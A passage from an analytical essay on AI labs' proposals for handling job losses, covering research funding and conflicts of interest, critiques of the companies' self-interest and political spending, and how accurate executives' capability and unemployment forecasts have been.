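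None of the reasons Anthropic has given fully explains its change of approach. In June 2025, when it launched its research program on AI's economic effects, Anthropic (2025) wrote that "publishing data alone is not enough" and that it must also discuss solutions. That explains why it went beyond data, but four months later it published a list that endorsed almost nothing. In June 2026 Anthropic said it was publishing recommendations because "we need to plan for the future now, even though we're uncertain," though in October 2025 it had treated uncertainty as a reason for keeping the options open.

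Other statements give reasons for somebody to act, but not for Anthropic to choose the policies. Anthropic has argued that only governments can comprehensively support workers through the transition. Amodei said that he warned about jobs to give policymakers and businesses the best chance to adapt, according to AP's *Anthropic Pledges $200 Million to Research AI's Impact* (2026). In the framework, Anthropic described its recommendations as the policies it currently found most promising on the existing evidence. It may have become more confident about some measures, or only more worried about time, but it did not say which in any of these statements.

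### The Economic Futures Research Fund

AP found few details about Anthropic's $200 million research fund on the day it was announced. Anthropic published some of the missing details on 22 July in *A research agenda for the Economic Futures Research Fund* (2026). The fund covers five subjects: how firms introduce AI, how people move to new work, income support, workers' stakes in AI-driven growth, and public investment in areas such as teaching and community health.

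Anthropic previously gave researchers grants of $10,000 to $50,000 for work they could finish in six months, but says it found many small grants hard to manage. It now expects to spend $5 million to $30 million on each project, and its budget would cover between 7 and 40 of them. One idea it would support is a "fire drill", in which a state rapidly expands its most promising training programs to see whether they still work at scale. Other ideas are guaranteed public jobs for displaced workers and long-running cash payments large enough to live on. Researchers would measure how the payments affect family stability and civic participation as well as work.

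Anthropic would also pay for studies of who bears the cost of taxes on AI companies. A token tax might come out of a lab's profits, or the lab might pass it on to customers. Supporters and opponents of the tax could both use the findings, and this is the best argument for a lab to fund research instead of promoting a policy.

The agenda is much less clear about who picks the grantees. Anthropic accepts proposals from universities, research institutes and nonprofits that have run large field experiments, but not from individuals. It doesn't name a selection panel, set out rules on conflicts of interest or promise that grantees may publish results it dislikes, either in the agenda or on *Economic Futures*, the fund's web page. It does want partners who will share what they learn publicly at key milestones, and individual contracts may add protections. But when Anthropic offered $5 million for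 research on how AI affects users' wellbeing, it said that grantees would work fully independently and publish their work as open-source projects. It could make the same promise for this fund, which is 40 times as large.

Schmidt Sciences, a philanthropy founded by former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and his wife Wendy, was more open about its choices. In January 2026 it gave more than $3 million to 19 studies of AI and work, selected from over 300 applications. Marine Technology News' *Schmidt Sciences Awards Over $3m to Study AI's Impact on Jobs* (2026) names the economists who helped choose the studies, including Acemoglu, Autor and Simon Johnson. Two other panelists, Marinescu and John List, also sit on Anthropic's council. So few economists specialize in AI and work that even an outside panel may include people with ties to a lab, which makes published rules on conflicts of interest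 more important.

OpenAI has stated its terms more fully, and some are restrictive. In June 2026 it invited economists to study AI's effects using its data, offering each project $25,000 plus $7,500 a month for a research assistant, a total of $70,000 over six months. OpenAI (2026) said that researchers would keep their independence in design and analysis, but they would see the data under a nondisclosure agreement and would have to coordinate publication with OpenAI to ensure accuracy, privacy, legal compliance and "appropriate context". A company has good reason to check that a paper doesn't expose its users. The requirement about context is vaguer, and a reviewer could use it to soften an unwelcome finding. OpenAI does not claim a veto, but an economist who hopes to use the data again has a reason to avoid a dispute with the company.

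### Who pays and what researchers find

Medicine has the best evidence on whether funding changes findings. In a 2017 review for Cochrane, an organization that assesses medical evidence, Andreas Lundh and colleagues pooled 75 papers that compared industry-sponsored drug and device studies with other studies. The sponsored studies were 27% more likely to report that the product worked and 34% more likely to reach a favorable overall conclusion. If 50 of every 100 other studies reported that a product worked, about 64 of every 100 sponsored ones would. The sponsored studies did no worse on the usual checks of method, so the difference probably came largely from choices those checks don't cover, such as which rival drug to test against and at what dose.

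Tobacco is a more extreme case. In 1998 Deborah Barnes and Lisa Bero examined 106 review articles on passive smoking. Of the reviews whose authors had ties to the tobacco industry, 94% concluded that passive smoking was not harmful, compared with 13% of the others.

These figures probably overstate the danger for Anthropic's fund. A drug company that pays for a trial of its own drug earns money if the drug succeeds, whereas Anthropic does not sell wage insurance. But Anthropic does gain if the public comes to believe that training and modest benefits can handle whatever AI does to jobs. Its influence is therefore more likely to affect which questions get funded than what the answers are. In 2015 The New York Times reported that Coca-Cola had given $1.5 million to help start a network of scientists who argued that people worried too much about calories and too little about exercise. Research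 on exercise can be sound, but paying for it drew attention away from sugary drinks.

Judged this way, Anthropic's agenda is better than a cynic would expect, because it includes taxes that would cost the company money. But it omits rules on the pace of job displacement, which Anthropic supported in June without offering a design. Researchers could still propose a study of such rules, because Anthropic welcomes ideas outside its agenda.

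Even sound research is less useful if readers distrust the funder. In 2012 Aaron Kesselheim and colleagues published an experiment in which 269 American doctors read summaries of invented drug trials. The odds that a doctor would prescribe a drug were about half as high when the summary named an industry sponsor as when it named the government's National Institutes of Health. The doctors trusted industry-funded trials less even when the trials were rigorous. An economist who takes $10 million from Anthropic and finds that retraining works may therefore persuade fewer people than one who finds the same thing with public money.

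Anthropic appears to tolerate inconvenient findings, at least from its own staff. McCrory's July essay, which IBTimes UK's *'Sugarcoating the Risk'* contrasted with Amodei's warnings, also predicted that AI would not noticeably raise unemployment within a year. But a reassuring report on jobs does a company little commercial harm. A finding that Claude was destroying entry-level work, or that a heavy token tax would do no damage, would better test Anthropic's tolerance.

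The Health Effects Institute in Boston offers a way to take industry money without giving industry control. Since 1980 it has studied air pollution with roughly equal funding from the Environmental Protection Agency and vehicle makers. Its own scientific committees choose and review the studies, and it publishes the results whether or not they suit the sponsors. Industry groups had disputed a Harvard study that linked fine particles in the air to higher death rates, but the institute's reanalysis, released in 2000, largely confirmed it. If several AI labs and the government shared the cost of a similar institute, no single lab could shape its agenda, and economists would not depend on one company for their next grant.

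### Forecasting harm and stopping there

A doctor will seem evasive if they tell a patient that an illness may be fatal, list nine treatments and refuse to say which is best. Anthropic was in a similar position in October 2025, five months after its chief executive forecast unemployment of 10% to 20%. Neutrality can also be convenient, because a company that doesn't endorse a tax avoids having to defend paying it.

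Patients ask doctors which treatment to choose because doctors know about treatments. An AI lab is more like a chemist who finds poison in a town's water. The chemist can identify and measure the poison and warn everyone, but might not know which pipes the town should replace. People probably wouldn't call that evasive unless the chemist also owned the factory upstream, in which case they would expect an offer to pay for the repairs.

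Windfall Trust asked whether Anthropic's June plan was a credible commitment or cheap talk, and suggested that sharing equity with the public when the company listed on the stock market would help answer this. Anthropic has committed a portion of its shares to an Anthropic Public Benefit Fund, although giving shares to a fund is different from giving them to citizens. A lab that recommends no policy can also be judged by what it does. If it gave detailed data to government statisticians and helped fund a research institute it did not control, it would be hard to accuse it of evasiveness.

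A company that has already decided which policy it prefers is not being honest if it presents itself as neutral. By June 2026 Anthropic had concluded that longer unemployment benefits should be the priority in a deep slump. Publishing another list of policy options without a recommendation would have hidden that preference, which might have influenced what went on the list. Pielke does not object to experts who openly say what they want, and by his standard the June plan was more candid than a second list would have been.

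## The charge that the proposals serve the companies

Some critics would object to what the labs say about jobs and taxes even if the economics were sound and the companies were open about their preferences. They argue that a company that warns of mass unemployment and then offers to share its wealth may be advertising its product and trying to win goodwill. They also argue that elected governments should decide how a country divides its income, and that a company that sets the terms gains power over the people who have to live with them.

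### Policy as a sales pitch

Two days after OpenAI published its April paper, Salvaggio (2026) argued in *OpenAI’s New ‘Industrial Policy for the Intelligence Age’ is a Policymercial* that much of it was advertising. OpenAI asked policymakers to help workers start businesses by using AI for the overhead, but proposed no federal or state action to bring this about. In its proposal for wider access to AI, it mentioned schools and libraries that lack it, then asked governments to speed up the energy projects that AI companies need. A government that took this advice would buy AI for people who could not afford it and help power the data centers.

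Anthropic's gifts can also spread its product. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic pays the members of Claude Corps, a fellowship program for nonprofits, and gives at least 400 host organizations $10,000 each and free Claude credits. Some of the hosts will presumably start paying for Claude when the credits run out.

Salvaggio also linked the April paper to OpenAI's coming share sale. This is weaker evidence, because Altman's interest in the subject is much older. Bélisle-Pipon (2025), in *AI, universal basic income, and power*, quotes him predicting in 2016, before OpenAI had a chatbot to sell or shares to float, that the country would eventually adopt some version of a basic income.

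Bélisle-Pipon, of Simon Fraser University, goes further. He argues that AI executives who call for a basic income are seeking a "social license", meaning public acceptance of AI throughout society. He borrows the sociologist Pierre Bourdieu's idea of symbolic violence, a form of domination that works because the people under it come to see it as natural. In his account, executives present job losses as inevitable and a monthly payment as the sensible response. If the public agrees, it stops asking who should own the technology, and people who lose their work are grateful for a small part of what the owners earn.

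The proposals may work on the public that way, but that does not show that the executives intend it. To show that basic income falls short, Bélisle-Pipon cites a study that Altman helped pay for. It gave 1,000 low-income people $1,000 a month between 2020 and 2023 and compared them with people who received $50 a month. The money helped with rent and groceries but did little for job quality, education or health. An executive who only wanted good publicity would have had little reason to help pay for a controlled trial that could show his idea's limits.

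Axios' *AI billionaires brace for pitchforks* reports that Altman has since moved toward "universal basic compute", which would give people access to AI's productive power instead of a fixed cash payment. The charge of self-interest fits this idea better than it fits cash, since people would receive something that OpenAI sells. Yet Bélisle-Pipon faults the executives for offering cash without free access to AI, and Salvaggio treats OpenAI's offer of access as a sales pitch. A company could satisfy both critics only by giving up some control over the technology, which is probably what both would ask for.

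The forecasts of job loss might also be advertising. In May 2025 David Sacks, then President Trump's adviser on AI, said on a podcast that job losses were a legitimate worry, but that Amodei kept choosing the most sensational version of such worries and that there was an agenda behind it. *The Man Who Saw Through Anthropic Before The Rest Of The World* (2026), on the conservative site Freedom Bunker, quotes him at length. If the forecasts are marketing, they have hurt the industry. In a June 2026 Pew survey, 71% of American adults expected AI to reduce the number of jobs, up from 64% in 2024, and in November voters rejected data centers in 40 of 41 ballot measures. Fortune (2026) reported that one of Amodei's critics has complained that his gloom makes business harder for the whole industry.

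The warnings could still impress investors and corporate customers, who are a different audience from voters in a town that doesn't want a data center. But Amodei and Altman both softened their forecasts in May 2026, while their companies were preparing to sell shares. Critics can call both the alarm and the reassurance sales pitches, but if the theory fits either kind of statement, people can't use it to decide which statements to disbelieve.

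### The government as a shareholder

Zuckerman (2026), in *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?*, suspects that public ownership of AI shares could be a form of insurance for the companies against regulation, Chinese competition and their own trouble making a profit, even though it sounds like a concession.

Senator Sanders's proposed fund, which would pay each American about $1,030 in its first year, shows how that might happen. If Congress then considered a strict testing law, or a trade rule that let in cheap Chinese models, and investors expected it to cut the value of AI shares by 30%, the next payment would fall to about $720. Legislators who voted for the measure would be cutting each constituent's payment by about $300 a year, and the companies' lobbyists would point this out to them.

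Sanders's fund would work differently from Norway's oil fund, which people often cite as a model. Norway takes money from oil and buys shares in thousands of companies around the world, so Norwegians depend less on oil as the fund grows. By Zuckerman's figures, it now holds more than $390,000 for each citizen. Sanders's fund could not sell its AI shares. That would keep the fund's votes in public hands, but it would also make Americans more dependent on the AI industry as the fund grew.

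Some of the doubters are on Sanders's side. Nolan, in *An AI-Funded Sovereign Wealth Fund Is Dangerous*, shares Sanders's fears about AI but points out that Congress can send everyone $1,000 a month without owning any stock, as it showed during the pandemic, and that the real limit on such payments is inflation. Nolan concedes that a dedicated account has political value. Social Security is hard to cut because people think of it as their own money. But if people felt the same way about the fund, it would be hard to do anything that lowered the value of the AI companies.

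The economist Dean Baker thinks AI is probably a bubble. In The National Memo's *Why We Don't Need (Or Want) Bernie Sanders' AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, he predicts that the fund would channel money to Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg, and he doesn't want to give President Trump more power over private firms. He would instead make every company pay its corporate tax in non-voting shares, so a 25% rate would mean handing over 25% of the stock. The public would then own part of the whole economy and have no special reason to protect AI.

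*AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms* (HR NEWS, 2026) reports that House progressives introduced a resolution on 29 October 2026 against bailing out AI companies if the boom ends badly. Nobody had proposed a bailout, but a government that owned half the industry would find it harder to refuse one. Some of this pressure exists even without a fund, because millions of retirement accounts depend on seven technology companies that have large investments in AI and make up about a third of the S&P 500 index.

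### Sacks and regulatory capture

Sacks's best-known accusation is about safety rules. In October 2025 he wrote that Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" and blamed it for a "state regulatory frenzy" that was hurting startups (Pietsch, 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*). Regulatory capture happens when companies shape the rules that govern them to their own advantage. If the charge is right, Anthropic is frightening governments into demanding tests and paperwork that a company with thousands of employees can manage but a startup cannot.

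A week later, *A statement from Dario Amodei on Anthropic's commitment to American AI leadership* (2025) described the company's principle as honesty about both risks and benefits. The details of the state laws are a better defense. California's 2025 law, which Anthropic endorsed, reserves its heaviest duties for developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, so most of the cost falls on Anthropic and its largest rivals. Sacks has interests at stake too. Axios' *New AI battle* (2025) noted that he and others on the White House AI team came from wealthy technology circles, and that Anthropic was raising billions to build technology it said it feared.

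The accusation is hard to apply to the jobs plan. Longer unemployment benefits and wage insurance would not impose compliance costs on startups or help Anthropic keep competitors out. Two other parts of the plan are closer to what Sacks had in mind. The requirement to report how firms deploy AI would cost small firms more in proportion to their size, unless Congress exempted them. Rules on the pace of displacement could make it harder for competitors to overtake the current market leaders.

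By September 2026, Amodei and Altman were calling for a slowdown, and Sacks challenged them to go ahead with one. Townhall's *David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff* (2026) reprinted the post in which he said that their two companies led the field and needed nobody's permission. He warned that slowing down only in exchange for the regulations they preferred would look like blackmail. Anthropic did act alone in November, when it announced its training delay. The same challenge applies to wealth, since a company that thinks the public should own part of AI can give away some of its own equity without waiting for Congress.

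### Who sets the terms

In a column in Arab News, the economist Noreena Hertz writes that Musk, Altman and other technology leaders sound almost like socialists when they describe a future of shared abundance. But she observes that Altman wants governments to socialize only the returns, and does not propose that workers or the public control OpenAI. The owners would keep the chips, models and platforms, and everyone else would get an allowance. She calls this "socialism from above".

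Hertz's objection would apply even if the payment were generous, because people who live on an allowance have little say over its size or over how the owners run the machines that fund it. She also asks who would support workers in countries with no leading AI company, and suggests an international fund financed by a small levy on the largest AI and cloud firms. These concerns hold even if the executives are sincere, because a company that designed the payment system would still have chosen which questions the public got to debate.

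Salvaggio found an old example of that way of thinking. In OpenAI's early days, Altman suggested using its technology for the good of the world and added that where the right use wasn't obvious, "the five of us would decide."

Some politicians and unions have pushed their own plans instead of simply accepting the companies' terms. Sanders had already called for a 50% tax on AI stock when he met Altman in early June 2026, and he kept that rate in the bill he introduced two weeks later. Axios reported that Senator Elizabeth Warren called for new taxes on wealth and data centers, citing Silicon Valley's own warnings about a "permanent underclass". In California, unions said in the spring that they had gathered more than 1.5 million signatures for a one-time 5% tax on billionaires to pay for health care, education and food assistance. Governor Gavin Newsom, a Democrat, opposed it, as did some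 wealthy people.

Warren's speech is evidence against the idea that a company controls a debate by starting it. She used the industry's forecasts to argue for taxes that the industry had not offered to pay. The worry about legitimacy is more serious when a company can also pay to influence elections or distribute large sums itself.

### Money in the midterms

Leading the Future and Public First, two political networks built with AI money, spent $79 million on 68 House and Senate races in 2026 (Stan, 2026, *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*). They work largely through super PACs, committees that can raise and spend unlimited amounts on elections. Leading the Future wants light regulation and a single set of national rules that overrides state laws. Its largest donors include the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman,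 and Brockman's wife. Public First wants stronger safeguards and has received much of its money from Anthropic.

Almost 30% of the total went into the Democratic primary for one House seat in New York City. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against Alex Bores, a state legislator who had co-written New York's law on AI safety, and Public First spent about $15 million supporting him. Bores lost to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety.

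The networks were fighting over who should regulate AI and how strictly, but voters elsewhere could easily have missed this. The Los Angeles Times' *'I got crushed'* (2026) reported that one advertisement praised an Oregon congresswoman for "fighting for local jobs" without mentioning AI. Reporters who traced the money do not describe either network campaigning for wage insurance, longer unemployment benefits or a tax on tokens.

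OpenAI says it has no affiliation with Leading the Future, although its global policy chief reportedly helped conceive the group. The $25 million from Brockman and his wife is 25 times the cash OpenAI has granted researchers to test its economic ideas. According to Common Dreams' *'Stand With the People'*, Brockman later told staff that the group reflected on the company and had become a distraction, and that he had no plans to give more. Representative Greg Casar, who leads the Congressional Progressive Caucus, took that as proof that pressure works and urged Democrats to refuse money from AI billionaires.

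Altman said in June that he would make no political donations in 2026 and would like money out of politics altogether. But he defended people in the industry who did give, arguing that OpenAI had to be able to fight back against competitors (Birnbaum, 2026, *Sam Altman rules out donations in 2026 US elections*).

OpenAI's record on California's SB 1047 is a more direct test of its sincerity. That 2024 bill included outside audits, incident reports and a public computing cluster, all of which resemble proposals in the April paper. OpenAI lobbied Newsom to veto it, which he did. Salvaggio allows that the company may have objected to a state making such rules, or to the details. Even so, OpenAI opposed a bill containing several measures like those it later endorsed. A similar test of its tax ideas will come when Congress considers a bill that specifies a tax rate.

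Anthropic's spending matches its stated views on safety more closely. Anthropic (2026) has given $40 million to Public First Action, the nonprofit associated with the network, on the condition that none of it goes toward electing or defeating candidates. The condition does less than it appears to, because the group can use Anthropic's money for public education and more of its other money for whatever else it wants to do. Anthropic's money made up half of the $80 million that the group had raised, according to Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election*. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) found that Amodei also gave $1 million of his own to the network.

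When Anthropic announced its second donation, it listed testing, transparency, security and export controls as the policies it was backing, but not unemployment insurance. It has promised five times as much for economic research as it has given to Public First Action. But it has paid only for studies of its jobs policies, while it has paid to build political support for its safety rules.

### Anthropic's 5%

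On 18 October 2026 Anthropic said it would commit 5% of its shares to a new Anthropic Public Benefit Fund. It hoped to list on the stock market as early as November. At the $965 billion valuation investors had agreed to earlier that year, the 5% is worth about $48 billion, or $142 for every American. Anthropic said that this commitment and earlier pledges by its founders and employees would together direct about 20% of its stock to public purposes.

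Stockholders have to approve the plan. After that, the board may, but does not have to, add another 2% of the company's shares each time Anthropic's value rises 50% above a baseline, which the company has not disclosed, according to Sultan and Shah in *Anthropic to commit 5% stake to new public benefit fund*. If the baseline were $1 trillion, the fund would start with $50 billion and could hold 7% of a $1.5 trillion company, or $105 billion, after the first increase. Anthropic compared this arrangement with the escalating share awards that technology companies give their executives, and said it was directing the equity to the public instead.

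The fund would be a limited liability company that Anthropic owns outright. An American private foundation has to pay out at least 5% of its endowment each year, which would be $2.4 billion on $48 billion. A limited liability company has no such minimum and discloses less. It can also do things that a charity can't, such as paying individuals directly, but Anthropic gets no tax deduction until the shares reach a public charity. An Associated Press story carried by Boston 25 News quotes Brian Mittendorf, an accounting professor at Ohio State University, who saw the announcement more as a plan to act later than as action now.

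Gary Marcus, a psychologist and longtime critic of the AI industry, more bluntly accused Anthropic of "playing games" by seeking public favor while keeping control and resisting disclosure. He is largely right about control. Anthropic's founders can give away most of their wealth without giving up power, because a single share with no economic value carries 50.1% of the vote on most matters, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’*. It is too early to judge his claim about disclosure, since the company has promised details of the fund's governance within months.

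A separate trust provides an important check on the founders. It elects a majority of Anthropic's board, and its trustees are supposed to have no financial interest in the company, according to NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?*. The trust would therefore choose most of the people who decide whether to add shares to the fund. Voters would choose none of them, and the objection about legitimacy is strongest here. Anthropic has said that the fund might pay "specific populations". A worker whom a state denies unemployment benefits can appeal and vote against the governor, but a worker left out of the fund would have neither remedy unless Anthropic chose to create one.

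Phil Buchanan, who runs the Center for Effective Philanthropy, welcomed the pledge but warned against the arrogance of earlier technology magnates who thought that success in business had taught them how to give money away. He advised supporting effective nonprofits that already exist. LeCun made a similar complaint about Amodei and economics. Anthropic did rule out the use of the fund that would have troubled critics most, saying that none of its equity would pay for lobbying or political donations.

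### One share for every child

Musk replied to Anthropic on X, recommending that it give the shares directly to the public. The next day he promised that in 2027 he would give one of his SpaceX shares to "every kid in America", and said this would be the first of many. Shares in SpaceX, which owns his AI company, xAI, had closed at about $146, so one for each of 73 million children would be worth about $10.7 billion.

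The gift is very large, but it is a small part of Musk's wealth. He owns more than 6.4 billion SpaceX shares, according to International Business Times' *Elon Musk Pledges a SpaceX Share to Every Kid in America*, so he would be giving away about 1.1% of them. If a newborn's share grew by 6% a year, it would be worth about $417 at 18, or 28 hours' pay at $15 an hour. Musk has not said whether children who are not citizens would qualify, or how he would deliver the shares. The terms of SpaceX's stock market listing partly explain the delay, because they stop him from trading most of his shares until June 2027.

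His proposal has one advantage over Anthropic's fund, because a child who owned a share would not depend on a company's choice of beneficiaries. But nobody can enforce a post on X, whereas Musk had already spent more than $276 million since July to help Republicans keep control of Congress, according to KSL's *Musk pledges go give a share of his SpaceX company*.

| | Asks of others | Has committed | Still open |
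|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Longer unemployment benefits, reporting by firms that use AI, and rules on the pace of displacement that bind every firm | $200 million for research; 5% of its shares for a fund it would own | Stockholders' approval, the fund's governance and who would benefit |
| OpenAI | A public wealth fund, higher taxes on capital, and stakes from rival labs | $1 million in research grants, plus credits; $250 million from its foundation for workers and communities | Whether it will hand 5% of its own shares to the government |
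| Elon Musk | A "universal high income" from the federal government | Nothing binding; a promise of one share per child | Who qualifies, and how and when the shares arrive |

A company's record on past promises is some guide to how far to trust these new ones. OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power to a team working on how to control superintelligence. Salvaggio reports that the team received 1% or 2%, on aging hardware, before OpenAI dissolved the team. Stockholders would at least vote on Anthropic's 5%, and investors would know about it before buying shares.

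### Self-interested and possibly right

A proposal can serve the person who makes it and still be good policy. An insurance company that campaigns for smoke alarms wants to pay fewer claims, but the alarms also save lives. Hertz compares asking today's AI owners to share their wealth with asking Victorian mill owners to invent the welfare state. But Otto von Bismarck, who also opposed the labor movement, introduced much of the welfare state when he gave Germany health insurance, accident insurance and old-age pensions in the 1880s. He did so partly to draw workers away from the socialists, whose organizations he had banned. German workers collected the benefits but gained little political power, and Hertz fears the same would happen again.

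Some of the companies' ideas would also cost them a lot of money, and a company trying to capture its regulators would not normally start with those. Under the annual tax Altman proposed in 2021, OpenAI would hand over shares worth $21.3 billion a year at its March 2026 value of $852 billion. The one-time stake he offered Washington this summer is worth only two years of that tax. Amodei's token tax would cut into the revenue from every sale, and it might push some customers toward open models they can run on their own machines without paying a lab.

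A company risks little by proposing a tax that Congress shows no sign of passing, so these proposals are weaker evidence of sincerity than paying would be. They still have some value, because opponents can quote them, as Warren did with the warnings. If a bill for a token tax reached the Senate, Anthropic would have to support it or explain why it had changed its mind.

Readers who suspect self-interest may learn more from what a company leaves out of its proposals. Baker's remedies include strong antitrust enforcement and open competition from cheap Chinese AI, which would both share the gains from AI through lower prices instead of government payments. Anthropic supports measures to hold Chinese developers back, including tighter export controls on chips. It cites national security, which may be a good reason. But the policy also protects Anthropic's prices, and economists it doesn't pay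 are better placed to estimate how much that costs everyone else.

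## How good the companies' economic forecasts have been

People can compare a company's forecast with what happened, whatever its motives for making it. AI executives have been good at forecasting what their models will be able to do but, so far, bad at forecasting how that will affect jobs. The best-known jobs forecast still has until 2030 to come true.

### What AI can do

In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026), Benjamin Todd, who writes about advanced AI, compared 18 months of forecasts, including his own, with the progress that followed. Almost everyone had expected too little. The general public and superforecasters, the people with the best records at predicting geopolitical events, underestimated progress the most. AI experts did better but still expected too little. Company leaders were mostly a little too optimistic. Todd's rule of thumb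 is that whatever company leaders expected within six months took between six and 18 months.

He made several of his own forecasts on a panel he joined in August 2025:

| Measure | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics | 32% by the end of 2026 (Todd, higher than most) | 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | 23% by the end of 2026 (Todd, higher than most) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
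| Length of task, in human working time, that AI completes 80% of the time | 3 hours by the end of 2026 (most forecasters) | 3 hours by April 2026 |
| Share of work tasks that people do with AI's help | 4% by the end of 2025 (most forecasters) | 5.7% |
| Combined yearly revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | $90 billion by the end of 2026 (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |

The experts' worst miss was in mathematics. In December 2024, more than 1,000 researchers who had published at the top AI conferences estimated when AI would solve a famous open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems. Their median answer was about 2054. OpenAI published a computer-checked solution to one in September 2026, roughly 28 years before the median estimate. Todd had given such a result a 7% chance by the end of 2027.

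However, people who don't run AI labs have sometimes made fairly accurate forecasts. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, reviewed a survey that asked people to predict AI's test scores at the end of 2025. The median forecast for FrontierMath was 40%, and the best score was 40.7%. For a test of simple computer tasks, the median forecast was 60% and the result was 72.6%. The respondents were far off only on a hacking test, where their forecast was 20 points too low. The labs may therefore have only a modest advantage over an interested crowd in one-year forecasts.

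Executives' forecasts are also harder to score than a panel's, because executives rarely say exactly what would count as success. In January 2025 Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, said that Meta and others would probably have AI that year that could work as "a sort of mid-level engineer". Axios reported this as a prediction that mid-level coders would soon be unnecessary. Zuckerberg's statement about what AI could do was at most a little early, but the prediction about coders' jobs has been less accurate. By May 2026 Indeed's job advertisements for software engineers had risen more than 18% in a year, though from a low base, while advertisements for all jobs had fallen 4.3%, according to Axios.

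The last two rows of the table measure adoption, which also exceeded the forecasts. Firms bought more AI than superforecasters expected, and workers used it more. If better models and faster adoption led directly to unemployment, the unemployment should have come early too. The commentator Richard Hanania found its absence more puzzling for this reason. In *AI Is Looking More and More Like a Normal Technology*, he grants that the industry was right about how fast AI would improve and asks where the growth and the job losses are.

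### What Amodei forecast

In May 2025 Amodei said that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level white-collar jobs and push unemployment to 10% to 20% within one to five years, or between May 2026 and May 2030. He gave no probability. In the same interview he described one possible future in which cancer is cured, the economy grows by 10% a year and 20% of people have no job.

The forecast combines the loss of half of entry-level white-collar jobs with unemployment of at least 10%, and the second claim usually implies much larger job losses than the first. Suppose a quarter of white-collar jobs are entry-level. Karger and colleagues, who surveyed economists and AI specialists, defined white-collar work narrowly as business and analytical jobs, about 20% of the labor force. Under that definition, losing half the entry-level jobs would add about 2.5 points to unemployment, even if none of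 the workers found other jobs. A broad definition, covering all managerial, professional, sales and office jobs, would include about 60% of workers. The same loss would then add about 7.5 points, raising a 4% unemployment rate to 11.5%. So unemployment reaches 10% only if the definition is broad and hardly anyone finds new work, or if AI also eliminates many jobs that are not entry-level office jobs.

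Some retellings have exaggerated the forecast. A policy brief from the Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research (SIEPR) describes it as the loss of half of white-collar jobs and 20% unemployment, leaving out "entry-level" and the lower end of the unemployment range. Amodei did not predict the loss of half of all white-collar jobs, which on the broad definition would be 30% of the workforce.

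He changed the wording in January 2026, when Axios quoted him as saying that AI would "disrupt" half of entry-level white-collar jobs, still over one to five years. This claim is easier to satisfy because a disrupted job may survive in a different form, and the five-year window now ends in 2031. The May 2025 version is better to score because it includes an unemployment rate.

### Unemployment and layoffs

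American unemployment was 4.0% in November 2026, slightly lower than when Amodei spoke to Axios. In a labor force of about 170 million, reaching 10% would take another 10 million unemployed people. To get there by May 2030, the number of unemployed would have to grow by about 240,000 a month for three and a half years. This is possible, since the rate went from 5% to 10% in 22 months in the Great Recession.

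Low unemployment makes the forecast less likely but doesn't refute it, as a rough calculation shows. Suppose someone gave the forecast a 50% chance in May 2025 and thought unemployment was equally likely to reach 10% in any month of the 48-month window. Six of those months had passed by November 2026, which should have lowered the chance to about 47%. But unemployment rarely doubles without first climbing for a year or more, unless something like the pandemic shuts businesses down, and it has not begun to climb. Ruling out the next twelve months as well lowers the chance to about 38%. The same adjustments would lower a starting chance of 5% to about 3%. The evidence so far should make people more doubtful, but their opinion will still depend mostly on what they thought at the start.

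Layoffs are a more direct measure, though a poor one. Fortune reported in December that Goldman Sachs had counted 208,000 layoffs that companies attributed to AI between May 2023 and October 2026, or about 5,000 a month. American employers lay off or dismiss roughly 1.7 million people in an ordinary month, so AI's share by this count is about 0.3%.

The count relies on what companies say. According to The Next Web's *Sam Altman says an AI jobs apocalypse is unlikely*, Altman said in February 2026 that some firms were "AI washing", or blaming AI for cuts they would have made anyway. Some companies also lay people off to pay for AI, rather than because AI has replaced them. Both practices would make the count too high. It could also be too low, because a firm that stops hiring does not announce a layoff. In the scenario that Axios published with Amodei's forecast, companies first stopped opening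 new positions, then stopped replacing people who left, and only later replaced existing staff with AI. Testing the forecast therefore requires looking at hiring as well as layoffs.

### Workers in the most exposed jobs

Researchers have looked for AI's effects on employment by comparing jobs that are more and less exposed to AI. The Budget Lab at Yale, a policy research center, counts a job as highly exposed if ChatGPT could save significant time on a large share of its tasks. If AI were destroying such jobs, the share of Americans working in them should shrink. The lab's researchers wrote for Brookings that the shares of workers in jobs with high, medium and low exposure had stayed remarkably steady since ChatGPT's release. They also found no rise in the share of unemployed people who had come from exposed jobs. As of March 2026, the lab still saw no meaningful change in the mix of occupations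 or in how long people from highly exposed jobs stayed out of work.

Axios reported a similar finding from Stanford researchers, that unemployment had edged up since 2023, but mostly in the sectors least exposed to AI.

These comparisons cover workers of all ages, but Amodei's forecast was about beginners. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025), Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen, also at Stanford, tracked employment by age and occupation using payroll records from ADP, which handles pay for many American employers. After generative AI came into wide use, employment of workers aged 22 to 25 in the most exposed occupations fell by 13% relative to others, while older workers saw little effect. Because the fall is relative, if employment in the comparison group had grown by 5%, the exposed group would be about 9% smaller than before.

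The Stanford and Yale results can both be right. People aged 22 to 25 make up roughly 8% of American workers. A 13% fall in a group of that size cuts an occupation's total employment by about 1%, which is too little to show up in the Yale comparison.

Whether AI caused the fall is less certain. Among the later studies that Karger and colleagues review, one by Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard found a similar decline among young workers in Denmark, but it was no larger at firms that had adopted generative AI. If AI were replacing beginners, those firms should have cut back more. Something else affecting the same occupations, such as weaker demand, might explain the decline in Denmark and perhaps in America. In the Stanford data, pay in exposed jobs rose while employment fell, which would fit firms keeping experienced staff and hiring fewer beginners. The American gap had nonetheless widened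 by the August 2026 revision of the Stanford study.

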